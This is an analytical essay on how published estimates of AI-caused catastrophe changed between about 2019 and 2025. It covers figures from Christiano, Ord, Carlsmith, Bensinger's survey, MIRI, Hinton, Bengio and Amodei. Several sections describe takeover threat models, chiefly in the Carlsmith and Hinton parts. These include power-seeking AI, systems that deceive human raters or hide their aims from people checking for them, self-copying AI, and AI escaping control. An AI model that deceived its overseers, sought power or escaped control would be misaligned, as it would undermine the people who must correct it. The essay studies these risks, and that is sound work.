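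In a December 2021 episode of the podcast AXRP, Christiano guessed that a failure to align AI makes the future 10% or 20% worse in expectation. When asked, he said this figure did not assume that alignment fails. If people failed as badly as possible, he said, the loss would be close to 100%. An expected loss of 10% could mean a 10% chance of losing everything, a 20% chance of losing half, or many other combinations, so it cannot be read as a chance of extinction. The estimate also does not show that he grew more worried between the interviews, because someone can start with a low probability for problems in general and still give a higher estimate for a particular one.

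Adam Gleave, interviewed the same month as Shah and Christiano, estimated a 10% chance that AI safety is very hard in the way that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues, and a 20% to 30% chance that it will almost certainly be solved by default (*Conversation on AI risk with Adam Gleave*). That leaves 60% to 70% for everything in between, so the total risk depends on how often those middle cases end in disaster. Assuming that disaster is certain in the very hard case and impossible in the easy one, and that the middle case has a 65% probability, the total risk is about 11% if 2% of middle cases go wrong and 23% if 20% do.

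AI Impacts set out to find optimists, so these interviews cannot represent the field, but they give some idea of what the field considered optimistic. Bergal called Shah's 90% "unusually large", which suggests that she expected most people in AI safety to put the chance of disaster above 10%, though few of them had published an estimate.

Shah sounded less sure in a later interview, 80,000 Hours' *Rohin Shah on DeepMind*. By then he thought nobody had very compelling arguments that AI built through machine learning would be dangerous by default, or that it would be safe by default. Without a second figure for the same outcome, we can't tell whether he had become more worried or only less confident in his 2019 reasons.

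### Ord's one in ten

In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord estimated a one in ten chance of AI catastrophe, which became the standard reference point for later estimates. He took the general view of experts to be that AI agents had about an even chance of outperforming humans at almost every task within the coming century. He argued that it would not be surprising if such agents then inherited the future, especially given how hard it looked to align them with human values. Given the even chance of such AI, his estimate implies about a 20% chance of catastrophe if it is built.

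Ord admitted that the case for AI risk was the most speculative of any major risk in his book. He thought it deserved attention anyway, because a speculative case for a large risk can matter more than a solid case for a tiny one, such as an asteroid strike. A sceptic can accept that principle and still dispute the 20%, which rests on Ord's judgment of how difficult alignment is and how well people will handle it rather than on a calculation.

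Shah's remaining 10% and Ord's 10% measure different things. Ord counted futures in which people survive but permanently lose control, which Shah largely set aside. Ord's figure covers a century, while Shah's has no end date. Ord also allowed for the chance that humanity would take the danger seriously and respond, whereas Shah was asked to leave out additional safety work. Ord's estimate would presumably have been higher without such a response, and Shah's lower with one. The two therefore probably disagreed more than a comparison of their numbers would indicate.

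Ord's estimate is closer to the earlier survey's than his unconditional 10% suggests. Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave a mean of 18% on the assumption that HLMI exists, and Ord's implied figure on a similar assumption is about 20%. The agreement doesn't mean much, because Ord's stated threefold margin of error puts his conditional figure anywhere from about 7% to 60%, and because he had helped formulate the survey's questions.

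In his 2024 talk *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord returned to his estimates and reported little change. He counted the nature of language models and governments' new interest as good news, and the much more intense race between companies as bad news. He gave no new number for AI. This is the only case from these years in which someone later revisited their own published figure for a stated outcome and period.

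### Whether AlphaGo changed any estimate

AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in March 2016, between the Global Challenges range and the 2019 interviews. The estimates above provide no evidence that the match made anyone think catastrophe was more likely. They include no one's figures from both before and after the match, and no later statement giving AlphaGo as the reason for a change. Ord contributed to the Global Challenges project in 2015 and gave 10% in 2020, at the top of its range, but that range was Pamlin and Armstrong's summary of other people's figures, not his earlier opinion. The 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers went out after the match and has no earlier round to compare with.

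The AlphaGo match seems more likely to have affected timelines than estimates of danger, because a program that wins sooner than expected is direct evidence about the speed of progress and only indirect evidence about danger. But the published timelines compared here don't show a shift. In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom's median respondent gave an even chance of HLMI by 2040. In August 2019 Shah gave, very uncertainly, about a 50% chance of AGI within two decades, which is almost the same date. The definitions and the people differ, so the similar dates don't prove that AlphaGo had no effect. Individuals may well have brought their dates forward without publishing either date.

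Shah's reasons help explain why a milestone like this might not change an estimate of catastrophe. When AI Impacts asked what could change his mind, his answers included historical cases of how AI researchers deal with problems and evidence about how much of human intelligence is innate. He cared about whether progress would be gradual and whether developers would correct mistakes, and a program's skill at Go is weak evidence about either.

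### Why the record is thin

The same few people appear repeatedly in the record. Müller and Bostrom thanked Ord and Sandberg for helping with the questionnaire and Armstrong for making graphs. Armstrong then co-wrote the Global Challenges report, which credits Bostrom with making the collaboration possible and lists Müller, Ord and Sandberg as contributors. All five worked at the Future of Humanity Institute. Christiano was a research associate there when AI Impacts interviewed him, and Bergal described Shah as a prominent member of the effective altruism community, which had close ties to the institute.

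Such overlap is normal in a small field. It makes agreement among the estimates weak evidence, though it doesn't make any of them wrong. People who share an office and read one another's drafts tend to start from the same arguments and surveys, so five estimates from such a group may provide little more information than one or two from people who worked separately.

The field's small size only partly explains the shortage of estimates. Most AI researchers had no occasion to estimate the probability of catastrophe, and some, like Dreyfus, thought that even asking the question was misguided. Those who took the danger seriously could reasonably doubt that a number would help, as Christiano's remarks about the lack of evidence suggest. Others may have kept high figures private for fear of looking like cranks. If so, the published estimates from these years are lower than the ones people held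 privately, and part of any later rise came from people who no longer worried about how they would sound.

A trend line that starts in this period can therefore rise or fall, depending on which estimate its author starts from. Going from 5%, the middle of the Global Challenges range, to Ord's 10% gives an apparent doubling in five years, but Pamlin and Armstrong never endorsed that midpoint. If the line starts from Müller and Bostrom's 18% instead, the estimate falls by almost half, but this compares a conditional estimate with an unconditional one.

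## Why alignment researchers became more pessimistic in 2021 and 2022

The first clear published case of someone becoming more worried came from Joe Carlsmith, who worked on existential risk at the grantmaking foundation Open Philanthropy. In April 2021 he put the chance of a particular kind of AI catastrophe by 2070 at about 5%, and by May 2022 he had raised it to more than 10%. Other alignment researchers also sounded more pessimistic in these years, but for most of them it is hard to tell whether their beliefs had changed or only what they were willing to say.

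### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) considers AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, hacking or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, and they model the world well enough to predict what gaining power over people would achieve. Money, computers and influence help with almost any objective, so a system like this with a badly chosen objective might try to gain them at people's expense.

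Carlsmith divided the route to catastrophe into six premises. Each probability assumes that all the premises above it are true.

| Premise, by 2070 | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
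| Some systems in use seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The two premises at 40% lower the estimate most. Carlsmith explained why alignment might be hard in a March 2022 talk, published as *Video and Transcript of Presentation on Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI*. If developers train a system on human ratings, a system much cleverer than its raters could earn top ratings by deceiving them. Training also selects systems that perform well, and a system can perform well while pursuing a goal other than the intended one. Similarly, evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but humans care about things like sex, food and status, and use condoms.

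Carlsmith still thought alignment would probably not be much harder in this sense. Developers might remove most power-seeking by training strongly against any they could see. To hide its aims, a system would also need particular incentives, such as caring about the long term and having enough to gain from being deployed, and would have to avoid being caught by people looking for this behaviour.

Carlsmith put the chance that humans would lose all power at 40%, given the previous premise of a trillion dollars of damage, because the step between the two is large. A trillion dollars is about six Hurricane Katrinas, and he thought people might well contain a disaster of that size, especially if AI improved slowly.

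A long chain of premises can understate a risk. People who judge a late premise may not fully imagine that all the earlier ones have come true. They may also hesitate to give any premise a very high probability, so each extra premise lowers the product. If Carlsmith's probabilities for the premises about alignment, damage and loss of power were each ten points too low, the corrected product would be 9.3% instead of 5.1%.

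Carlsmith replied to this objection in the discussion under *Draft report on existential risk from power seeking AI*. He argued that not splitting a claim into premises can hide how many things have to go wrong for it to be true. He also rewrote the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He admitted that this was a weak check, because he had become used to thinking in terms of the original six premises. He thought he should add a percentage point or two for power-seeking disasters in which one of the premises was false.

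He called the estimate unstable. His low and high guesses for each premise gave overall estimates from about 1% to about 40%, and his central figure moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about.

Rohin Shah assigned his own probabilities to the premises of Carlsmith's argument for the Alignment Newsletter, without first looking at Carlsmith's. He got 3%, then raised it to about 4% after deciding he had set one premise too low. He had given a 10% chance of extinction through hostile AI in 2019, but that figure had no end date, so the lower estimate doesn't show that he had become less worried. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) thought Carlsmith's estimate was too low, partly because he expected advanced AI significantly sooner.

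### Bensinger's survey of safety researchers

Rob Bensinger, who also worked at MIRI, had criticised an analysis on the Effective Altruism Forum for giving some AI disasters too low a probability. The analysis was apparently Carlsmith's draft, since a comment under the draft mentions checking a claim with a survey. In May 2021 Bensinger sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk. He wrote directly to MIRI's research team and people who had recently left OpenAI. For OpenAI, DeepMind, Open Philanthropy, the Future of Humanity Institute and the Center for Human-Compatible AI, representatives distributed the survey there. Forty-four people answered, or about 38%, and none gave DeepMind as their affiliation.

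Both questions asked how likely it was that the overall value of the future would be "drastically less than it could have been". One attributed the loss to too little technical research on AI safety, and the other to AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended. The median answers were 20% and 30%, and the means were about 30% and 40%. Neither question had an end date or assumed that AGI would be built.

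The answers varied widely, with one person giving about 2% for both questions and another giving 98% and 96%. Part of this variation was related to where people worked, as seen in the answers about AI systems not doing what was intended.

| Group | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 40% | 30% |
| MIRI, five people | 80% | 70% |
| OpenAI | 21% | 26% |
| Everyone who named an organisation other than MIRI | 28% | 26% |

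MIRI's answers raised the overall mean less than this might suggest. Without those five people, the mean would fall from 40% to about 35%.

A commenter who kept a database of about 15 published estimates found that the survey's result ranked about fourth highest, above the figures from Carlsmith, Ord and Shah and the range from Pamlin and Armstrong. This puzzled him because most of those estimates came from people at the organisations Bensinger had surveyed.

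The wording of the questions explains some of the gap. They also covered futures in which humanity survives and prospers but achieves drastically less than it could have. One respondent who answered 20% to both questions said the figure would have been lower if only disasters counted. Another gave 50% for AI systems not doing what was intended but thought 15% fitted the most plausible narrow reading. When a reader asked how large a loss had to be to count, Bensinger replied that losing a tenth of the galaxies humanity could reach would be an existential catastrophe. Few people outside this community would use that term for a future 90% as good as possible.

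Bensinger suggested that pessimists might have been keeping quiet in public for fear of sounding like cranks. In support, one reader said he had noticed himself giving unusually low chances of transformative AI arriving soon when talking to people he thought high figures would put off. He had also given his real figure of 65% in an earlier survey on AI risk, but felt uneasy because he expected respected colleagues to say 10%.

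The commenter with the database reasonably objected that if people shaded their public estimates downwards, anonymous surveys should have come out higher, but three earlier ones had also given lower figures than Bensinger's. The most similar ran in August 2020, and 75 of 135 AI safety and governance researchers responded. They gave a median probability of 10% and a mean of 23% for an existential catastrophe due to AI at any time. The survey's definition included people misusing AI, which should have pushed the answers above Bensinger's.

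The two surveys differed in too many ways to show that the median estimate tripled in the nine months between them. The 2020 survey went to several organisations that Bensinger left out, and only one of its respondents who named an affiliation was from MIRI. It also offered a list of answers with fourteen options below 10% and only two above 90%, which may have made low answers seem normal, whereas Bensinger let people type any number. Bensinger's respondents knew that he was worried, and some had probably followed the argument that led to his survey.

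The 2020 survey also asked about the next fifty years, a period that ended in 2070, as did the one Carlsmith's estimate covered. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 12%. Carlsmith's first figure was therefore typical of the field, or slightly high, since he counted only disasters caused by power-seeking AI.

Bensinger's results also don't fit a simple trend toward pessimism. In 2017 he predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organisations would give more than a 10% chance of drastic, permanent loss from unsolved technical safety problems. In 2021 only 11 of the 19 researchers from those organisations gave a chance that high. Bensinger thought that the field had probably changed since 2017 and that his prediction might have been wrong when he made it.

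### Which of Carlsmith's premises moved

In May 2022, Carlsmith added a note to his report giving his new estimate as more than 10%. He wrote that his probabilities for the premises had shifted, but not which ones or why. Only some combinations of changes to those probabilities could produce the new estimate.

Faster AI progress would mainly raise the probability of Carlsmith's first premise, that such systems would be possible by 2070. Raising it from 65% to 100% would have increased the total only to 7.9%, so earlier dates cannot explain the whole revision unless they also made other premises more likely, for example by leaving less time to make AI safe. Certainty about either the incentives or the trillion dollars of damage would also have left the total below 10%. A change to a single premise could have taken the total past 10% only if the probability for the difficulty of alignment or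 for the loss of all human power had risen from 40% to 78%. Smaller increases in both would also be enough, since at 56% each, with everything else unchanged, the total is 10.1%.

At least part of the change was therefore probably in how dangerous he thought these systems would be, rather than how soon he expected them to arrive. He may also have raised his estimate for disasters outside the six premises, but he had put their probability at only a percentage point or two.

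The revision is harder to interpret because Carlsmith's central figure had already varied between 1% and 10% with his mood. His new figure of "more than 10%" could mean 11%, just outside that range, or 30%. In a later essay, he wrote that over the years he had come to give less weight to his gut feeling that doom was less likely than his arguments implied. That change would raise his estimate without any new evidence about AI.

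### What MIRI's leaders believed and what they said

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, did more than anyone else to spread pessimism in these years. In a discussion that MIRI published in November 2021, he called the situation "incredibly grim" and said he saw no way out through hard work alone. He thought almost everyone in AI safety was avoiding the central problems and working on projects likely to produce a publishable paper. He said Christiano was one of the few people trying to have foundational ideas, but that all of those ideas were wrong. Yudkowsky hoped for a "miracle", by which he meant a surprise that would show part of his picture of the world was wrong.

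On 1 April 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky published a post announcing that MIRI's new strategy was "Death with Dignity". He measured dignity by humanity's log odds of survival. The odds are the chance of surviving divided by the chance of not surviving, and each doubling of the odds adds the same amount to their logarithm. Going from a 0.1% to a 0.2% chance of survival therefore adds about as much dignity as going from 33% to 50%. This gives people a reason to keep working even when success looks almost impossible.

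Readers wondered how much of Yudkowsky's post was an April Fool's joke. Bensinger replied, in a comment that Yudkowsky and Soares approved, that the title was a joke and the claim of zero probability was not strictly literal, but that the post honestly described Yudkowsky's views. *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, a response to the post, also treats its content as serious, since Yudkowsky had said much the same on other dates. It instead recommends the attitude of someone who is losing at the card game Magic but keeps looking for the cards that could still win.

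Yudkowsky gave the full argument in June 2022 in "AGI Ruin", a post listing many reasons to expect disaster. His main reason was that people must align a dangerously powerful system correctly on the first critical attempt, because a failure would kill everyone, leaving nobody to learn from it. He argued that tests on weaker systems would not be enough, since methods that work on them may fail on a system that can outwit its testers.

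Christiano replied the same month. He agreed that there was a good chance of AI systems permanently taking power from humanity, and that much safety research was not addressing the hardest problems. But he thought Yudkowsky was confusing the claim that people may have only one chance with the first system that could overpower them with the claim that they can learn nothing about alignment before then. Christiano expected AI to improve gradually enough for researchers to study similar failures in weaker systems, and he expected those systems to help with alignment research. On this view, the risk depends largely on how well experience with weak systems carries over to strong ones, which neither man could test in 2022.

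Little of Yudkowsky's pessimism was new. In 2014 the *Financial Times* reported that Soares saw only a 5% chance of programming sufficient safeguards into advanced AI. According to Bensinger, Soares became more hopeful after the 2015 Puerto Rico conference, when cooperation seemed possible, and for a time gave humanity a double-digit chance of success. He lowered his estimate again as the politics worsened and he came to think less of some of the people who had impressed him. Bensinger said that MIRI's leaders had, overall, gone from "really quite gloomy" to "even gloomier".

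The five MIRI answers to Bensinger's survey (66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%) are better evidence, because they date from eleven months before "Death with Dignity". In April 2022 Bensinger thought that the range of views at MIRI had not changed much since the survey. Many readers first learned from the post what MIRI staff had believed for some time. The post may also have been prompted by a change of plan. Bensinger guessed that Yudkowsky and Soares had become less sure how to reduce the danger directly and more convinced that frank public discussion would help.

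Changes in outlook are also hard to see in estimates near the top of the scale. If someone's estimate of catastrophe rises from 95% to 99%, it gains only four percentage points, but their estimated chance of survival falls by four-fifths, from 5% to 1%. MIRI's leaders could therefore have lost much of their remaining hope without much change in a published p(doom).

### The Future Fund's offer to change its mind

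In September 2022 Nick Beckstead of the Future Fund, a charitable fund backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, announced that the fund would pay anyone who could change its estimates about AI. He said the judgments behind the fund's AI spending had received too little scrutiny, and that mistakes could waste hundreds of millions of dollars. The probabilities in the announcement were his own and not necessarily those of the rest of the team.

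| Proposition | Beckstead's estimate | Estimates that would win $500,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity goes extinct or loses most of its potential because it loses control of AGI, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 15% | 7% or 35% |
| AGI arrives by 2043 | 20% | 10% or 45% |
| AGI arrives by 2100 | 60% | 30% |

An entry that moved either of the first two estimates below 3% or above 75% would win $1.5 million. AGI here meant roughly AI that could do any human job for $25 an hour or less. The fund would judge the entries itself, but a panel of superforecasters could award smaller prizes if it thought the fund had judged unfairly.

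Beckstead's 15% assumes that AGI arrives by 2070, so it can't be compared directly with Carlsmith's original 5%. Beckstead gave a 60% chance of AGI by 2100, with the yearly chance starting about twice as high as it would be at the end of the century. This implies about a 42% chance by 2070, and 42% of 15% is about 6%, which is close to Carlsmith's original figure and below his revised one. The comparison is rough, because Carlsmith's dangerous systems are not the same as AGI and Beckstead gave no deadline for the disaster itself.

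The competition might have shown which arguments could change a well-informed person's estimate, and by how much. But FTX went bankrupt that November and the Future Fund's team resigned, more than a month before the deadline. Beckstead, writing in a personal capacity, said it seemed very unlikely that anyone would be paid. Open Philanthropy set up a smaller contest, which it described as the "spiritual successor" to the Future Fund's (Open Philanthropy, 2023).

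### How well each cause explains the change

GPT-3 cannot explain Carlsmith's revision, because it came out in 2020, before he gave either estimate. Later models could have played a part. Google's PaLM, a much larger language model, appeared in April 2022, a month before his note, but he did not name it or any other system as a reason. Beckstead said that progress in deep learning had convinced him that AGI within five to ten years could not be ruled out, but had not moved him far from his existing models. He was talking about when AGI might arrive, not how dangerous it would be. Shorter timelines contributed to Soares's disagreement with Carlsmith, but that does not show that they made either of them more pessimistic.

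There is better evidence for disappointment with alignment research, though mainly at MIRI. In a later strategy update, MIRI quoted Soares's judgment of December 2020 that the research effort it had begun in 2017 had "largely failed". Yudkowsky's complaints about the field a year later fit this, as does Bensinger's remark that Yudkowsky and Soares were less sure what to do. MIRI had placed its hopes in a particular kind of research, so the failure of that research would affect its staff more than people with other plans. Christiano was more hopeful about research on existing systems and remained less pessimistic overall.

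Social influence may have made researchers more pessimistic, but its effect is hard to measure. Carlsmith warned that the people he discussed AI risk with most were his friends and colleagues, who were "heavily selected" for being worried about it. He expected this to distort his views in ways he could not fully correct. Those who commented on his report included Yudkowsky, Soares, Christiano, Shah and Carl Shulman, who advised Bensinger on the survey questions. Carlsmith also thanked Beckstead for guidance throughout the project. Beckstead later cited Carlsmith's probabilities as reasonable when explaining his own 15% estimate, so the agreement between their estimates is not independent confirmation.

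The MIRI posts affected some readers. One wrote that "Death with Dignity", together with another report on alignment, had persuaded him that nobody knew what to do and that he should work on the problem himself. Another writer, offering advice on coping with despair, said that events in April 2022 had made many people much more pessimistic about humanity's future. Neither gave figures from before and after, so it is unclear how much readers' estimates changed. Some readers may also have become more pessimistic because the argument was good, which would be no reason to discount their estimates.

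Opinions still varied widely, although pressure to conform should have narrowed the range. The judges of Open Philanthropy's 2023 contest estimated the chance of existential catastrophe, if AGI arrived by 2070, at between about 5% and 50%, according to Open Philanthropy's *AI Worldviews Contest*. They shared an employer and much of the same reading, including Carlsmith's report. Open Philanthropy then gave several of the prizes to sceptics, including David Wheaton, whose entry put the default chance that AI would pretend to be aligned at less than 1%.

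## Why high estimates multiplied in 2023

Until the end of 2022, people who published a probability of AI catastrophe were mostly writing for one another. After ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out, journalists began to ask AI researchers how likely one was. During 2023 four prominent people answered with figures of 10% or more: Paul Christiano, who had left OpenAI in 2021 and ran the nonprofit Alignment Research Center; Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google; Yoshua Bengio, a professor in Montreal; and Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic.

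Christiano gave figures on the podcast Bankless in late April and published more in his own post at about the same time. *OpenAI's former top safety researcher says there's a '10 to 20% chance'* (Bove, 2023) reported the podcast figures. Hinton gave his in an interview for The Spectator's *'We may be history'* (2023). Bengio spoke to the Australian broadcaster ABC and Amodei to a podcast. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) quote both interviews in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Scher and colleagues work at MIRI and want governments to halt the most advanced AI development, so they had a reason to choose alarming quotations.

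The table sets out their figures.

| Date in 2023 | Estimate | Outcome | Horizon | Source | First statement or revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | Christiano, 10–20% | AI takeover with many or most humans dead | None given | Podcast, in Bove | First for this outcome |
| April | Christiano, up to 50% | "Doom" | Shortly after human-level AI | Podcast, in Bove | First for this outcome |
| April | Christiano, 22%, 20% and 46% | Takeover, mass death and an irreversibly bad future | Mostly ten years from powerful AI | His own post | First for these outcomes |
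| May | Hinton, 50% | AI kills humanity | None given | Interview in The Spectator | First figure, after a change of mind |
| July | Bengio, 20% | AI "turns out catastrophic" | None given | ABC interview, quoted by Scher and colleagues | First figure, after a change of mind |
| October | Amodei, 10–25% | Something goes catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization" | None given | Podcast, quoted by Scher and colleagues | First figure |

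No row in the table records a person revising an earlier estimate, so to find out whether anyone changed their mind, we have to look at what these people said about their earlier views.

### Christiano's several answers

In his April post, Christiano wrote that people often asked him for the probability of a really bad outcome from AI, and that the question has many versions with different answers. He answered three versions. He defined "powerful AI" as AI good enough to make human labour obsolete.

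| Outcome | How the total adds up | Total |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 15% from systems that humans build, 7% from smarter systems that those systems build later | 22% |
| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI | 11% through takeover, 9% through other causes such as more destructive war or terrorism | 20% |
| Humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of powerful AI | 22% takeover, 9% mass death from other causes, 15% other failures such as a permanent dystopia | 46% |

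A newspaper could fairly report Christiano's p(doom) as 11%, 15%, 20%, 22% or 46%. Most humans die in only about half of his takeover scenarios. More than half of his 46% involves no takeover and comes instead from wars, unwise commitments and other ways people might ruin their future during a period of very fast change.

Two news outlets covered the same podcast but put different numbers in their headlines. Bove's used the 10% to 20% chance of a takeover that leaves many or most people dead, while The Independent's, *ChatGPT creator says there's 50% chance AI ends in 'doom'*, used the highest number Christiano gave. Well-informed readers also confused the outcomes. One commenter on the post, who put the chance of an irreversibly bad future at 80% to 90%, had thought Christiano's estimate of the same outcome was closer to 20% than to 50%.

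All these estimates assume that people will try to prevent disaster. Christiano said that his 15% estimate for a takeover by systems built by humans would rise to about 50% if nobody tried to avoid one. He told readers to treat the percentages as having half a significant figure, and said that he might answer 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after without having learned anything new. Only the 15% had much to do with his own research.

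In a 2019 interview with AI Impacts, Christiano said that failure to align AI made the future about 10% worse in expectation. He called the number made up, and it covered only cases in which people try to build an AI that does what they want and the AI isn't trying to do so. The closest 2023 figure is his 15% chance that humans build systems that take over. The difference may not reflect a change in his view, because the two figures agree if such a takeover would destroy two-thirds of the future's value on average. A partial loss fits his views, since he believed in 2019 that a future run by unaligned AI was "probably not that bad".

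Christiano also said in 2019 that his figure would be more than 10% if AI came soon. By 2023 that looked more likely, which could have raised his estimate without any change in how dangerous he thought AI was. The numbers are therefore not good evidence that he became more worried, and the biggest change was in the size of his audience.

### Hinton's change of mind

Hinton did change his mind. He had shared the 2018 Turing Award, the most prestigious prize in computing, for his work on neural networks, which are programs that learn by adjusting the strengths of connections between simple units. In early May 2023, Fortune (2023) reported that he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether AI would become more intelligent than people. He told The Spectator that he had previously ignored the possibility of AI wiping out humanity and now saw a significant chance of it.

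For most of his career Hinton had assumed that the brain learned better than any computer, and that AI would improve by becoming more like it. In his last years at Google he looked for learning methods that could run on brain-like hardware. They worked in small networks, but as the networks grew, the standard digital method pulled further ahead. By early 2023 he suspected that this was because digital learning was better, not because his methods were flawed.

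The digital advantage Hinton stressed most was that copies of a neural network can share what they learn. Developers can run thousands of exact copies of one network, each of which reads different text and works out how its connections should change to predict that text better. The software then averages the changes and applies the result to every copy, so each one benefits from what all the others read. People can't do this because no two brains have the same connections, so they have to put what they know into words, which is slow. Hinton told the BBC that it was as if 10,000 people automatically knew whatever any one of them learned, according to Fortune (2023). Brown reports in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* that Hinton said at a conference that week that language models have far fewer connections than a brain but know about a thousand times as much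 as any person.

Progress also came faster than he had expected. He told The Spectator that he was shocked when Google's language model PaLM could explain why a joke was funny. He had thought AI might become smarter than people in 50 or 100 years, but now thought it might take 20, or perhaps five.

These reasons support the claim that AI will soon be smarter than people, but that need not make it dangerous. Hinton's argument for the danger was much the same as Carlsmith's, that a system which sets its own subgoals will seek more control. He gave the example of a baby in a highchair who learns to control his mother by repeatedly dropping a spoon for her to pick up. He added that if several advanced AI systems competed, the one that made the most copies of itself would replace the others, and kindness to humans might not help it win.

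That evolutionary worry applies only if AI systems can copy themselves. As long as companies decide which systems to copy, selection should favour those that customers like, and customers mostly want obedient ones. The argument about control is harder to dismiss, because people will want AI agents that can set subgoals without supervision. But that argument was already years old by 2023. Hinton now thought such machines might arrive within his students' working lives, and perhaps his own.

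Hinton may have changed his mind some time before he announced it. Google had introduced PaLM in April 2022, a year before he spoke out. He said that anyone who works for an organisation censors themselves to some degree, and that he left Google partly so that he could say what he believed. His resignation may therefore have made the change look more sudden than it was.

### Hinton's figures from 2023 to 2025

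The Spectator's interviewer asked Hinton how likely AI was to wipe out billions of people. Hinton said he did not want to give a number. When the interviewer pressed him, he said that someone who faces two alternatives and understands very little about them should say 50%, which he called a very sloppy summary of the philosopher Blaise Pascal.

Giving every possible outcome the same probability produces different answers depending on how someone lists the outcomes. If the options are that AI kills humanity or it doesn't, extinction gets 50%. If they are extinction, survival without human control and survival with human control, extinction gets 33%. Hinton was therefore using 50% to say that he did not know, which makes it a poor starting point for a trend.

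In 2024 Hinton said he thought the risk was above 50%, but that 10% to 20% seemed plausible once he took into account other people's lower estimates. He also said that he tended to be slightly depressive. Left to himself, he would say that nobody had a clue and choose 50%, but he moderated his answer because other people thought they had some clue. The 50% he gave in 2023 was his own judgment and the 10% to 20% he gave in 2024 was a compromise with his colleagues' views, so the lower figure doesn't show that he had become more hopeful.

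In December 2024, news outlets reported that Hinton had raised his estimate. He told BBC Radio 4 that there was a 10% to 20% chance of AI causing human extinction within thirty years, having previously given a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome. The Irish Examiner's headline was *'Godfather of AI' shortens odds of the technology wiping out humanity*. NDTV also called the new figure an increase, but its account of the conversation is less clear. Asked whether his view had changed, Hinton replied, "Not really, 10% to 20%." Asked whether the odds had gone up, he said, "If anything", and remarked that people had never had to deal with things more intelligent than themselves.

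There is some evidence that Hinton's estimate rose slightly. His new figure is for extinction, a narrower outcome than the catastrophe in his earlier figure, and he said that AI was progressing much faster than he had expected. However, 10% is the bottom of his new range, and the wording of the outcomes comes partly from journalists. Hinton also said that his view had not really changed, so the phrase "shortens odds" suggests a larger change than he described.

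In a 2025 interview with CBS, Hinton gave a 10% to 20% chance that AI would take control from humans, the same range he had earlier given for extinction. According to Fortune, he said that AI, especially AI agents, had developed even faster than he had expected, and that AGI might arrive in ten years or less. Takeover is a broader outcome than extinction, since people might survive it. If both estimates were precise, he would have lowered his estimate of extinction while becoming more alarmed about the pace of progress. More probably, "10% to 20%" had become his standard answer to any question about AI disaster.

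In March 2024, Elon Musk said he probably agreed with Hinton that AI had a 10% or 20% chance of ending humanity. In the CBS interview a year later, Hinton said he agreed with Musk. Lists that include both men separately therefore partly count one estimate twice.

### Bengio and Amodei

Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton, also said he had changed his mind. In April 2023, soon after signing an open letter calling for a pause in AI development, he wrote that he probably wouldn't have signed it a year earlier, and cited the unexpected acceleration of AI as a reason. In July he told a US Senate subcommittee that many leading researchers, himself included, had revised their forecasts for human-level AI from decades or even centuries to a few years or decades.

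Bengio gave his figure of 20% in the same month. He set no time limit on it, and his phrase "turns out catastrophic" leaves open whether the survivors could recover. He had published no earlier figure, so the size of any increase is unknown, but his account suggests why his estimate might have risen. Someone who expects human-level AI in two hundred years can put the danger in this century close to zero without having any view about whether such AI would be safe. If that person comes to expect it within a couple of decades, they have to decide how dangerous it would be, perhaps for the first time. Bengio and Hinton both seem to have gone through this in early 2023.

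Amodei had worked on AI safety long before 2023, and he led a company whose founders left OpenAI partly over safety. In July, *A.I. could become too independent for us to control* (Oreskovic, 2023) reported his warning that AI might escape human control. In October, he put the chance that something goes "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" at 10% to 25%. That wording covers misuse, war and loss of control, and it doesn't require everyone to die.

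In 2025 Amodei gave a 25% probability of what the blog post *On AI Doom* quotes as a "really, really bad outcome." The post notes that he called himself an optimist for thinking the probability was only 25%. That figure was the top of his earlier range, so it doesn't show whether his estimate had risen. Someone who believed 25% all along could have given both answers, and so could someone who moved up from 12%.

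The wording had also changed, from a disaster on the scale of civilisation to "really, really bad" in 2025. The later phrase might include less severe events, in which case we should expect a higher number even if Amodei had not changed his mind. Neither statement had a time limit, and he does not appear to have said that he was updating an earlier figure. The evidence is too weak to call 25% a revision. Axios was still giving his estimate as 10% to 25% in September 2026.

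*On AI Doom* also shows how easily lists of estimates can mislead. It gives Hinton's figure as 50%, while Axios gives it as 10% to 20%. Both figures are genuine, but a reader who compared the two lists by date could wrongly conclude that Hinton's opinion had changed greatly.

### The pause letter and the extinction statement

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Bove reported 1,100 signers, including Musk, and Brown reported more than 27,000 by early May. The letter warned of "profound risks to society and humanity" but gave no probability. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority on the level of pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds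 of researchers and executives signed it, including Hinton, Bengio, Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

Someone could reject the pause proposed in the March letter and still fear extinction, as Hinton did. He had not signed the letter, and he told The Spectator that there was no chance of a pause because China would continue if Western companies stopped. The May sentence proposed no policy beyond making the risk a priority, which made it easier for people who disagreed about policy to sign together. A person who gave extinction a 1% chance could also sign it as readily as one who gave it 50%, since even 1% would make AI one of the largest dangers in the world.

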